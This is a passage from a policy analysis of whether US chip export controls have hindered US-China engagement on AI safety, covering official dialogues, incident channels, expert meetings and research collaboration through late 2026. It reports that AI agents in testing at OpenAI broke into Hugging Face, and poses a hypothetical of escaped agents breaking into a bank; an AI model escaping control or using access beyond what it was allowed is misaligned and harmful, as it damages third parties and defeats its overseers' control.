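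Sullivan said the negotiation took more than a year, so it must have begun by mid-November 2023, no more than about a month after the second round of controls. It continued after the complaints in Geneva and after Biden announced tariffs the same day, quadrupling duties on Chinese electric vehicles to over 100 per cent. It also continued after Beijing suspended arms control talks in July.

China's position had changed in that time. After the Geneva talks, The Diplomat noted that the United States had publicly promised to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, while China had so far been silent. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the statement the most significant advance in a process with modest results.

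The statement is stronger evidence if Beijing gave something up to make it, and Beijing had no known plan to let a machine make nuclear decisions. Sullivan argues that the statement was still hard to get. Russia had opposed similar language in international bodies, and Beijing would show a difference with Moscow by accepting it from Washington. Sullivan helped conduct this diplomacy and may overstate its difficulty, but disagreeing with Russia was a real diplomatic sacrifice for Beijing.

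The talks continued despite the controls, which critics of the controls have to explain. But the two governments needed more than a year to say something that both already believed, and defenders have to explain that delay. The controls might have contributed to it, though Sullivan attributes it to a general Chinese scepticism about American proposals to reduce risk and to the problem with Russia, and does not mention chips.

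### The gap after Geneva

Sullivan says he urged the incoming Trump team to continue the AI dialogue, but they took a more laissez-faire view and "didn't seem particularly interested". At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, China joined dozens of countries in signing a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain refused to sign. Beijing was still willing to join an international text on AI after Washington had issued the December controls and put Zhipu AI on the Entity List. But France was the host, so China's signature is only weak evidence of how Beijing would have treated an American proposal.

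Xiao (2026) points out in *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* that the two countries had no formal AI talks for two years after Geneva. For most of that time, Washington's lack of interest explains the gap better than Chinese anger about chips does.

It does not explain the eight months between Geneva and Trump's inauguration. The approaching American election gave both governments a reason to wait, and Beijing may also have been in no hurry to meet again because the Geneva meeting had not brought it any chips. Governments seldom announce that they are letting talks lapse, so a list of formal suspensions would miss a case in which chip controls made officials slower to answer invitations or less willing to propose a date.

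Trump and Xi discussed AI in 2025 despite their countries' trade dispute. That autumn China issued what Sullivan calls "extreme" controls on rare earths. At the end of October the two leaders met in Busan, South Korea, and agreed to "work together" on AI, according to The Economist. The promise included no specific commitments, and the two governments did not agree to restart official AI talks until May 2026.

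### When Beijing did suspend talks

Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, says earlier attempts at AI dialogue either turned into airings of grievances or broke down over unrelated issues. Taiwan is the clearest example of an unrelated issue that can end talks.

Pelosi arrived in Taiwan on 2 August 2022. In the week after she left, almost 200 Chinese aircraft entered Taiwan's air defence zone, and the Chinese military fired missiles into the waters around the island, according to The Wire China (2025). On 5 August the Chinese foreign ministry cancelled three sets of military talks and suspended cooperation in five other fields, including drug enforcement and climate change, neither of which concerned Taiwan.

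Beijing did something similar in July 2024, when it suspended talks on arms control and non-proliferation that had begun only the previous November, and blamed American arms sales to Taiwan. In both cases Beijing stopped useful talks in protest over a separate dispute, which makes it more informative that it did not announce a similar suspension over the chip controls.

One reason may be that China could answer a trade restriction with one of its own. The day after the December 2024 controls, it banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, metals used in chips and weapons. Apart from military exercises, it had no comparable response to an American politician's visit to Taiwan, so it cut off contacts that Washington valued.

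China also regards Taiwan as its own territory, and it suspended talks as a public warning against treating the island as a separate country. Chip controls, by contrast, are a long series of technical rules, and suspending talks after each new one would soon leave few talks in place.

Talks on AI also gave Chinese officials a chance to ask for the controls to be lifted, as they did in Geneva, and they would have lost that chance if they had ended the talks. If this explanation is right, linking the talks to the controls can keep a rival attending, at least while it still hopes for concessions. Chinese officials would have less reason to attend if they gave up that hope.

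Sullivan suggested another reason in a 2025 interview with the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. He said that Chinese officials complain about the controls "at great length" but also largely believe that China will make better chips of its own and that the controls will fail. That belief could make them less inclined to risk a diplomatic break. This explanation does not fit well with how much attention they gave the controls in Geneva, and Chinese AI companies describe the chip shortage as a serious constraint. Trade retaliation is a better supported explanation, because Beijing did retaliate that way.

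The Taiwan crisis also helped to bring on the chip controls. A former American official told The Wire China that Beijing's reaction to Pelosi's visit created an "enabling environment" for them. The official said the controls were not a direct response and that work on them was already well under way, but that it became more urgent. Later in August, Washington told Nvidia that it would need licences to sell its A100 and H100 chips to China. The crisis had already led to the suspension of official channels before the new controls of autumn 2022, so the controls did not cause the suspensions.

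The suspensions were also selective. Beijing stopped its arms control talks in July 2024 but kept negotiating the nuclear statement with Washington until November. In August 2022, however, it cut contacts that included regular meetings on avoiding military accidents at sea, while Chinese ships and missiles were operating around Taiwan. A channel for warning of AI accidents could close in the same way during a crisis over Taiwan, even if Washington had lifted every chip control.

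## New restrictions and new talks in 2026

The United States and China resumed official talks on AI in 2026 while Washington kept adding restrictions, once three days before the presidents met. The year is a better test of the critics' argument than 2022 was, because Beijing now had an AI dialogue it could break off in protest.

Beijing did not announce a break in talks. But the 2026 agreements required little of either side, and by early December there was little public sign that officials had carried them out. The year's events are therefore good evidence that restrictions need not stop Beijing from talking, but they are weak evidence about whether it would still accept a demanding commitment.

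### From Beijing to New York

During Trump's visit to Beijing in May, he and Xi agreed to open an official dialogue on AI and to set up a Board of Trade to negotiate tariff cuts. They also agreed to build what the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) calls "a constructive relationship of strategic stability", and Xi has used the same phrase since.

By 4 June, about three weeks after the summit, the US Commerce Department had moved to close what it saw as loopholes in its chip rules, even as the two sides prepared to talk. China's commerce ministry urged Washington to "correct its erroneous practices", according to Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026), but did not threaten to retaliate.

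The short-lived June order on Anthropic's models provides almost no evidence of how Beijing reacts to containment, because the order also applied to allies and Anthropic already did not serve China.

On 5 August, Beijing announced measures to counter American curbs (China Daily, *Measures unveiled to counter US curbs*, 2026). On 8 September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of copying American models through "industrial-scale" distillation (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). Beijing replied that the United States was trying to suppress Chinese companies and build a "monopoly of the AI industry" (ABC News, *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation*, 2026).

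Days later Dario Amodei of Anthropic called in an essay for slower AI development and for cooperation with China, but also for keeping the chip controls. China's foreign ministry responded by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

Twelve days after the accusation, Vice Premier He Lifeng met Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in New York to discuss AI. Beijing had rejected both the charge of copying and Amodei's remedy but still came to the talks, so its distrust was again selective. It also had a practical reason to attend, since refusing to discuss AI could have spoiled Xi's state visit to Washington, which was due later that week and mattered to China for many other reasons.

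### The New York talks

Bessent and US trade representative Jamieson Greer met He and the Chinese trade negotiator Li Chenggang at JPMorgan's headquarters on 20 September. According to Stanciuc, Bessent proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Bessent presented this as a communication channel rather than a treaty. Greer said the talks excluded export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment.

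The Chinese side was less forthcoming. Li called the talks "not bad" and confirmed that they had covered AI. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, described "candid, in-depth and constructive exchanges" but, as Stanciuc notes, did not address the American proposal. Beijing accepted a channel within the week, so Chinese officials were probably either saving the announcement for the summit or still waiting for approval.

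The next day Bessent told CNBC he hoped the two sides could agree on the main risks, including AI agents that escape control and attacks by non-state groups, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* (2026) ("Bessent says China and the US will hold AI safety talks again in Shenzhen in two months"). He mentioned that in July, agents being tested at OpenAI had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He held OpenAI's management responsible and said the laboratories could slow down whenever they liked.

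### The September agreements

At the end of Xi's visit, each government published its own version of what the two leaders had agreed, and ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese State Council announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", with the next exchange "in November 2026". Both said the dialogue would cover risks and benefits, and that the two countries would establish a communication channel for incidents.

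The American and Chinese versions differed mainly in what they called the technology. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for all AI. The Chinese version used "AI" throughout. The disagreement is harmless in itself, but the two governments may also have trouble agreeing on words that matter, such as "incident".

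Neither government defined that word. Bessent's proposal in New York had covered only incidents that were a matter of national security, but both September announcements omit that threshold. Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough, or what each side would tell the other. As far as outsiders can tell, the channel has not yet been set up. In a speech on 10 November Bessent still described it as something the two sides had "agreed to establish", and EconoTimes reported a week later that nobody had said publicly who would staff it.

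How useful the channel is would depend on the threshold. Suppose AI agents escape from a test at an American company and break into another American company. Washington might treat this as a domestic matter and tell Beijing nothing. If the same agents broke into a Chinese bank, Beijing might mistake the intrusion for an attack by the American government. An alert would be most valuable in the second case, because it could stop China from retaliating for something no American official had ordered. Bessent seems to have meant this when he said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (quoted in ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

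Containment could discourage a government from sending such an alert even if it never stops a meeting. For example, a Chinese developer might lose control of a model while training it on American chips in a rented data centre in Malaysia. To explain the accident, Beijing might have to reveal where the chips are and who is using them, and Washington could then cut off the supply. No such case is known, but a list of meetings would not show whether a restriction had weakened a safety measure in this way.

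### The rule on rented computing power

The rule that BIS issued on 16 November, which took effect immediately, made this problem more realistic. Besides the licence requirement for data centres that rent out large amounts of computing power, it requires foreign data centres that serve companies from China, Russia, Iran and some other countries to identify their end users. It also adds licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

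BIS issued the rule on the day Trump left for Asia, three days before he was to meet Xi in Shenzhen. This timing makes it the most demanding test on record of whether restrictions undermine engagement on AI safety.

The Chinese government responded the next day. A foreign ministry spokesman called the restrictions "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" and promised "necessary measures", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times reports that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington were to "insist on going its own way". The ministry's language had hardened since June, when it had only urged Washington to change course.

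Xi still met Trump as planned and welcomed him at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012, according to Ng (2026), *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

By early December Beijing did not appear to have carried out its threat, though it had retaliated within a day of the December 2024 chip controls. The trade truce of autumn 2025 may explain the difference. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) lists Chinese commitments to effectively remove export controls on rare earths and other critical minerals, and to end retaliation against American chip companies. Beijing's most effective responses to a chip rule would break one of those commitments and put the truce at risk.

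Beijing may also be waiting to raise the new rule as a grievance when the two sides negotiate over what follows the truce, which runs until 10 January 2027. A few quiet weeks therefore do not prove that it has accepted the rule.

### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met for an hour on 19 November, on the sidelines of a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Three accounts of what they agreed about AI have appeared, and each is different.

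Trump told NBC that both leaders wanted "minimum guardrails" for AI but had not discussed what the minimum would be, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). On the same day, he said publicly that he opposed strong regulation of AI.

Bessent described a more specific agreement on military AI, telling CNBC that the presidents agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", AsiaOne reports. In the same interview, he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

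The broader version, which requires humans to take part in every military decision, would bar drones from choosing their own targets. The narrower version requires human approval only for the launch of a major operation, so a commander could order an attack and let the drones pick their targets. This version would change little, since it is hard to imagine either country letting a machine start a major operation by itself.

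Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi as saying that the two countries should coordinate more closely against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". It presents this as Xi's view of what ought to happen and does not mention military use. The only source for the military understanding is therefore Bessent, an American official who took part in the trip and called it a major achievement. He may well be right about what the presidents said to each other, but Beijing has not publicly committed to his wording.

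| Promise | American account | Chinese account | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular dialogue (September) | "SI Dialogue"; next exchange "by November" | "AI Dialogue"; next exchange "in November" | One round in New York before the agreement; no confirmed session since |
| Incident channel (September) | A channel for "SI incidents" | A channel for "AI incidents" | No public threshold, staff or procedure |
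| Humans in military decisions (November) | Bessent gives a broad and a narrow version | Xi says AI must stay under human control, without mentioning the military | Known only from Bessent |
| Guardrails (November) | Trump says both leaders want a minimum | Xi calls for closer coordination on safety risks | No definition |

### Whether the November session took place

It is unclear whether the AI dialogue met in November as promised. Bessent said on 10 November that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. MacCarthy (2026) wrote in *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track* that technical discussions would take place before the presidents met.

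Neither Xinhua's account of the presidents' meeting nor the report of Bessent's interview the day after mentions such a session. On 24 November, a photo caption in the Chinese magazine Caixin still described the next round as due that month. The caption accompanied Gilad Abiri (2026), *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* ("What the US-China AI dialogue should discuss next"), a commentary that treats the dialogue as ongoing. Neither government appears to have announced a cancellation.

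The presidents agreed to the Board of Trade and the AI dialogue during the same visit, so the two are useful to compare. The board held its first meeting by video on 13 November, and China's commerce ministry announced it six days later, according to Ng. The ministry had also announced the AI talks in New York within days. It appears not to have announced a November session of the AI dialogue, which suggests that the session did not take place or was too informal to announce.

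Officials could have discussed testing on the sidelines of the summit without calling it a session. They could also have delayed the session, as their predecessors did after Geneva. If the new rule caused a delay, that would be the critics' best evidence of the year. But officials might equally have run out of time or preferred to wait for the presidents' next meeting, at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

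### Two forecasts about the Nvidia scandal

The rule on rented computing power followed a scandal at Nvidia. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in the second week of November after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive. She had led Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese firms. Investigators suspect Megaspeed of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China.

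Commentators disagreed about how the scandal would affect the AI talks. Thorbecke, a Bloomberg columnist, wrote that it was "extinguishing already faint hopes for cooperation" on safety. MacCarthy called this the conventional wisdom and rejected it. On 13 November, he predicted that the scandal would bring tighter chip controls, through either Congress or the administration, but would not "scuttle" the safety dialogue.

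MacCarthy's prediction about the controls came true within three days, although the Commerce Department had already said it was finalising the rule. His forecast about the talks has held up better than Thorbecke's, but it is only half confirmed. The presidents met and discussed AI, and Bessent said they reached a new understanding about its military use. He also said the spying allegations did not come up in their meeting. Hopes of cooperation had therefore survived, at least between the two leaders.

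However, MacCarthy's forecast was about the safety dialogue, and it is not known whether that dialogue met. If it did not, Thorbecke could argue that the leaders kept up appearances while the practical work stalled. A few weeks is also too short to test the longer-term versions of both forecasts. The scandal gave new momentum to several bills in Congress, and a law passed in 2027 could still disturb the talks.

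### The same officials for both policies

The two governments kept chip controls off the agenda in New York but made almost no attempt to have different institutions handle the controls and the AI talks. CCTV's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026) ("Commerce ministry: China and the US hold first dialogue on AI") names He and Bessent as the leaders of the AI talks, and Global Times reports that follow-up work will stay within the trade consultations. In May 2025 the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures a Historic Trade Win* had named He, Bessent and Greer as the officials in charge of trade negotiations, and all three took part in the AI talks sixteen months later.

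Even the separation by agenda was lopsided, because the two sides could discuss China's export controls on minerals but not America's export controls on chips. Guancha's *美财长：美方愿与中方讨论人工智能“共同风险”* (2026) ("US Treasury secretary: US willing to discuss 'shared risks' of AI with China"), a Chinese summary of reporting by the American outlet Axios, lists rare earths among the subjects in New York. Chinese negotiators are unlikely to be persuaded if Washington replies that the minerals go mostly into ordinary goods and the chips into weapons and surveillance, since Washington has also blocked chips for civilian companies.

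They also know that Washington has bargained over export controls before. As part of the 2025 truce, it agreed to delay until 10 November 2026 a rule aimed at affiliates of blacklisted Chinese firms, according to Fox Business' *White House unveils details of 'historic' trade agreement with China*. That gives them good reason to keep asking about other export rules, especially when they face the same American negotiators. This linkage began in the trade talks well before the AI dialogue became part of them.

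The Commerce Department, which runs the export controls, may have been more cautious about restricting exports than Bessent, who might have been expected to protect the talks. In November Bessent publicly complained that Commerce had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. On the day BIS issued its rule, Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed those restrictions to avoid a "blow up" with China, ABC News reports. Trump said he could understand both sides.

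If Trump is right, the desire for good relations held back containment. Most of the debate is about whether containment harms engagement, but defenders of the controls should also worry about engagement weakening containment. An official protecting a summit may leave a smuggling route open for another few months. Commerce and the Justice Department dispute the suggestion of neglect. They said Commerce opened its investigation of Megaspeed in 2024, asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, and sent agents to inspect the company the following month.

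Putting one person in charge of both policies also has advantages. Bessent has authority that a technical agency such as CAISI lacks. He has a reputation in industry as a pragmatist, according to Guancha, and he had helped to calm a dispute between Anthropic and the White House. He can also tell a Chinese vice premier how the AI talks fit with Washington's other policies, which may prevent some surprises.

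The disadvantage is that the AI talks now depend on the trade talks. The 2024 Geneva meeting was separate, with its own delegations, and could in principle have survived a collapse in trade negotiations. If the truce broke down, the present dialogue would probably lose its leaders' attention and perhaps its meeting dates. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told Wu that the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management after the September summit looked like an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". This effort would help the AI dialogue only if the dialogue gets its own working-level staff.

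### Other explanations for the agreements

Beijing may have kept talking for several reasons other than tolerance of the controls. The most obvious is the trade truce, which gave both governments a reason to keep the whole relationship calm. The September summit extended the truce by two months, and the two sides were also working on tariff cuts covering about $30 billion of goods from each country. Walking out over AI would have put all this at risk. Bessent said in September that relations had become much more stable since the previous autumn and that he expected this to last.

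The truce explains Beijing's restraint in November better than it explains the decision to talk about AI. It was already in place in late 2025, when Trump and Xi promised only to "work together" on AI, and the formal dialogue came half a year later, so something else must have moved AI up the agenda. If the truce lapses in January and the AI dialogue continues, the dialogue cannot have depended on the truce.

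Fear of accidents may have moved AI up the agenda. ABC News reported that by September the dangers of AI had become more urgent in both countries. Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, spoke of "a growing need" for cooperation. A report on frontier AI safety from a committee affiliated with China's internet regulator assesses risks in terms familiar to Western researchers. MacCarthy takes it as a sign that Beijing is ready to discuss cyberattacks, biological weapons and human control of AI.

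The timing only partly fits this explanation. The presidents agreed to talk in May, two months before the break-in at Hugging Face, so the break-in cannot have caused that decision, though it may well have shaped what followed. Bessent proposed the incident channel to the Chinese in September and cited runaway agents when he explained it. But the two governments still have not agreed on what an incident is, and they probably would have by now if both were badly frightened. China's foreign ministry was still complaining about fearmongering a week before the New York talks, and Trump said at the September summit that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

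The simplest explanation is that the promises require very little of either government. Neither has agreed to limit a model, open a data centre to inspectors or report any specific kind of incident. Trump could endorse guardrails and oppose regulation on the same day because nobody had specified the guardrails. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reports that the two leaders set out contrasting approaches in Shenzhen. Beijing has no reason to withdraw from commitments that do not restrict it, so agreements like these can survive a new chip rule.

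A promise that commits neither country to much may still be useful. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, said before the September summit that a formal agreement might be "near impossible" but was also unnecessary. In her view, the presidents only needed to "create political space" by acknowledging that AI endangers both countries. Officials and scientists who want to cooperate could then do so with less fear of seeming disloyal, which on this view matters more than the wording of the agreements.

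The promises were easy to make, which weakens the claims of all three positions. Critics cannot say that restrictions prevented the agreements, but they can say that only trivial agreements survived. Supporters of separation can point to talks that excluded chips, but Beijing had little to lose by accepting that agenda. McGuire's argument that pressure produces limits gains the least support, because Bessent was already talking about keeping human judgement "firmly in command" of AI on 10 November, six days before BIS issued its rule. The rule is therefore unlikely to have produced the understanding on military AI.

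A more demanding subject would make a better test. Abiri suggests the dialogue should next address what developers must do before releasing a system. An agreement on that would bind companies in both countries, and some would have to delay products or use scarce computing power for tests. Beijing would then have to decide whether to accept these burdens in an agreement with the country that is restricting its access to chips.

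The US government may by then have less freedom to choose when to impose restrictions. According to MacCarthy, the Senate's version of the annual defence bill includes proposals to give Congress power over exports of advanced chips, require companies to track chips after sale, and press allies to restrict more chipmaking equipment. If these became law, a president could not easily postpone them to protect a summit, as Trump or Lutnick can with a rule.

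## Contacts between scientists, companies and safety institutes

Scientists and companies can keep talking when governments aren't. Joint research and unofficial meetings should have continued after October 2022 if containment harms engagement mainly by worsening relations between governments, but declined if it makes people afraid of contact.

The evidence is mixed. Organised dialogues on AI safety multiplied under the controls, but everyday contact between researchers has become more awkward, and Chinese organisations take no part in some of the most practical safety work.

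### Joint papers

Papers with authors in both the United States and China are the easiest kind of contact to count. Bucknall and colleagues tracked the foreign co-authors of American researchers on AI safety, counting a paper once for each foreign country where it had an author. China overtook Britain as the largest source of these co-authors in 2017 and stayed ahead. Most American safety papers had no foreign author.

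The series stops at the end of 2022 because the later data were incomplete, so it covers less than three months of the chip controls. Most papers from those months would have reported work that began earlier. No published count seems to compare joint safety papers from before and after October 2022.

Such a count would also depend on what qualifies as safety research. *Still a drop in the bucket*, by ETO, a data project at Georgetown University, used a machine-learning model and a deliberately broad definition to find about 45,000 safety articles released between 2018 and 2023, or about 2 per cent of all AI research. About 30 per cent had an author at an American organisation and 12 per cent had an author at a Chinese one. ETO left out articles published only in Chinese, though this should matter less for joint papers, which usually appear in English.

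Publication counts for AI as a whole suggest that US-Chinese collaboration began to decline before the chip controls. Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney analysed 1.4 million publications from the past 25 years and found that US-Chinese partnership in AI peaked in 2019, according to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026). American scientists also blamed visa restrictions and the China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage from Trump's first term that ended up targeting mainly scholars of Chinese heritage. The chip controls came three years after the peak, so they may have deepened the decline but could not have started it.

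More recent figures show no collapse in collaboration between the US and China. WIRED's *The US and China Are Collaborating More Closely on AI* found that 141 of 5,290 papers (2.7 per cent) at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had authors at institutions in both countries in 2025, compared with 134 of 4,497 (3.0 per cent) in 2024. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) found that the two countries' collaboration made up about 12.4 per cent of all international collaboration in five branches of AI, more than any other pair of countries. But the two countries also publish the most AI research, so they would probably come first even if their researchers were somewhat wary of each other.

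*Whose fairness?* (2026) examined research on bias in AI, a field related to safety, and found 29 joint papers between the United States and Britain, 14 between the United States and Germany, and 13 between the United States and China. Chinese and German researchers each contributed to 60 papers in the collection, so Americans co-wrote 22 per cent of China's papers and 23 per cent of Germany's. In this field at least, American researchers seem to work with Chinese colleagues about as readily as with German ones.

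### The expert dialogues

The longest-running Track II channel on AI, a dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University, began before the controls. It started in October 2019 and has run for twelve rounds, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026). Private foundations fund it, so neither government can end it by cutting a budget. In August 2024 the two sides published a glossary that sets out American and Chinese definitions of AI terms side by side, and they updated it in January 2026.

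Other channels opened after the controls. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), a report by Concordia AI, counted eight unofficial or semi-official dialogues on AI since 2022. The controls evidently did not prevent these dialogues, though ChatGPT's release may have encouraged them, as it encouraged official talks.

The best-known series of meetings is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), founded by Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) ("Preventing AI-driven attacks from causing large-scale harm to society") lists five meetings.

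| Meeting | Place | What the participants called for |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Ditchley Park, near Oxford | Coordinated global action on AI risks |
| March 2024 | Beijing | Five "red lines" that AI systems should not cross |
| September 2024 | Venice | Emergency plans, proof that systems are safe, and research on verification |
| July 2025 | Shanghai | Red lines and research on systems that are safe by design |
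| April 2026 | London | Joint action against AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse |

Most of the prominent participants are academics, but some have government experience. The 24 signatories of the Beijing statement included Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and British government officials, according to AI Safety in China. The statements have also become more practical. In Venice the participants discussed how to enforce the red lines they had drawn in Beijing, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). In the resulting statement, IDAIS (2024), they urged governments to support safety institutes and independent research on how to check developers' safety claims.

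### Whether anyone acted on the statements

Chinese officials have paid attention to the scientists. In July 2025 the Communist Party secretary of Shanghai, Chen Jining, met Geoffrey Hinton and other guests of the World AI Conference, TMTPost reports. Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for work on neural networks, had just signed the IDAIS statement in the same city. At the conference Zheng Nanning, an expert who had briefed China's Politburo on AI that April, warned that people could lose control of self-improving AI, according to AI Safety in China's *Special Edition*.

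A year later Xi spoke of "loss of control" at the conference. DigiChina's *Forum* describes the phrase as new. Chinese policy had long called for "controllable" AI, but that word can also refer to political control or a preference for domestic technology. The IDAIS scientists had been warning of the same danger, but Xi has many other advisers, and there is no public evidence that the phrase came from the dialogues.

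Governments moved more quickly after the London meeting in April 2026, but they and the scientists were probably both reacting to Mythos, the flaw-finding model Anthropic had announced ten days before the meeting. The participants warned that within a year, groups with little technical skill could acquire some of the cyberattack abilities of states. In May, Bessent said Washington and Beijing would "set up a protocol" to keep AI models away from non-state groups. MacCarthy and Schonander call the Mythos announcement the turning point for official talks.

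It is harder to find a company that changed a test or delayed a release because of these statements. The closest parallel is the commitments AI companies made in Seoul in May 2024, two months after the Beijing meeting. The companies promised to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be unacceptable, which is similar to drawing red lines. But the British and South Korean governments organised those commitments, and safety researchers had been proposing such thresholds for some time.

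### When Washington lists the partner

Washington has restricted some of the organisations it might want to engage on safety. Zhipu AI signed the Seoul commitments, and BIS put it on the Entity List in January 2025. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence helped host the 2024 IDAIS meeting in Beijing, where its founding chairman, Zhang Hongjiang, and his successor, Huang Tiejun, took part, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. In February 2025 researchers from the academy helped launch China's network of safety institutions. BIS listed the academy a month later, in a batch of organisations it linked to China's military.

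BIS gave military reasons in both cases, and an organisation can help an army while also doing useful safety work. But a Chinese laboratory deciding whether to join an international safety initiative could reasonably conclude that joining won't protect it.

Zhipu's conduct since its listing gives critics of the listing little evidence that it undermined engagement on safety. Companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised to publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit of February 2025, less than four weeks after Zhipu was listed, and Zhipu does not appear to have met that deadline. The listing is a weak explanation for this, because a company would need to start work on a framework months in advance, and some signatories that faced no restrictions were late too.

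The listing did not stop the company, which now calls itself Z.ai, from discussing safety. Its co-founder Tang Jie has spoken publicly about safety evaluation and responsible deployment, according to Tsinghua University's centre for international security (CISS). Such remarks are easy to make, so they do not establish that Zhipu tests its models more thoroughly than before.

The Beijing Academy belongs to the China AI Safety and Development Association. The association held the World AI Conference's first plenary session on safety four months after the academy was listed. IDAIS also returned to China that month, but with the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute as its Chinese host. The organisers may have wanted to avoid a listed partner, or they may equally have wanted a new city, since IDAIS has never met in the same place twice.

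Neither listing appears to have stopped the listed organisation's safety work. But American laboratories may now avoid proposing joint tests to either organisation, and there is no way to count the proposals they decided not to make.

Siddiqui and colleagues note that the Biden administration created exemptions so that American companies could work with Chinese organisations on technical standards. With a similar exemption for safety testing, American researchers would at least know what they may do.

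### The NeurIPS dispute

Legal uncertainty damages contacts between scientists, as it did at NeurIPS in 2026. On 23 March the conference's organisers published rules saying that they could not review or publish papers from organisations under US sanctions. The rules linked to a database that included the Entity List, according to WIRED's *AI Research Is Getting Harder to Separate From Geopolitics*. As written, they would have barred researchers at Zhipu and the Beijing Academy.

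NeurIPS's original rule was broader than American law required. Four days later the organisers apologised and blamed a misunderstanding with their lawyers. The corrected rule, in NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility*, excludes only people and organisations on the Treasury's list of Specially Designated Nationals, whom Americans may not do business with, and anyone affiliated with them. Baptista reports for Reuters that Washington often uses this list against militants and drug traffickers.

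By then Chinese scientific bodies had retaliated. On 25 March the China Computer Federation urged Chinese researchers not to submit papers to NeurIPS or do other academic work for it, according to Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026). Two days later the China Association for Science and Technology stopped accepting applications for funding to attend the conference. The association accused NeurIPS of bringing "political hegemony into academic exchanges", according to Tang's *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization* (2026).

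The Wire China reported in April that, despite the apology, the association still refused to count papers at the 2026 conference as academic achievements. A Chinese scientist who had helped run earlier conferences said many colleagues would not submit papers because they feared that doing so would seem "politically incorrect" and harm their careers. WIRED's count for 2025 predates the dispute. The same count for the December 2026 conference in Sydney would be the first good measure of how much the dispute reduced the number of joint papers.

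NeurIPS's move to exclude Chinese laboratories is the clearest known case of containment reducing contact between researchers. The organisers had misread complicated rules, and no official in Washington had told them to exclude the laboratories. Chinese institutions then imposed limits of their own that outlasted the mistake. NeurIPS covers far more than safety, but safety researchers also present their work there.

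Americans also limit their own contacts. Ren Mengye, a computer scientist at New York University who was on the organising team in 2025, told The Wire China that people worry about whether they should give a talk at a Chinese university. A professor at an American public university said "everyone tends to overreact" to be safe. These are individual impressions. WIRED's figures suggest that many researchers still work together, though perhaps mostly those who already knew each other.

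Beijing had begun restricting contact before the NeurIPS dispute. In early 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, because they feared that travellers might reveal secrets or that American authorities might detain them. The fear of detention comes partly from American enforcement, since Canada arrested a Huawei executive at Washington's request in 2018. Beijing would worry about secrecy even without chip controls.

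Meetings in other countries avoid some of these problems. Leading Chinese AI companies missed the 2025 Singapore conference, but it still produced a statement with 88 signatories from 11 countries. A second meeting followed in May 2026. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's resulting *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) names Xiao Yajun of Huawei alongside researchers from Fudan and Zhejiang universities and Japan's AI Safety Institute. Huawei has been on the Entity List since 2019, so a listing does not by itself keep a company out of such work.

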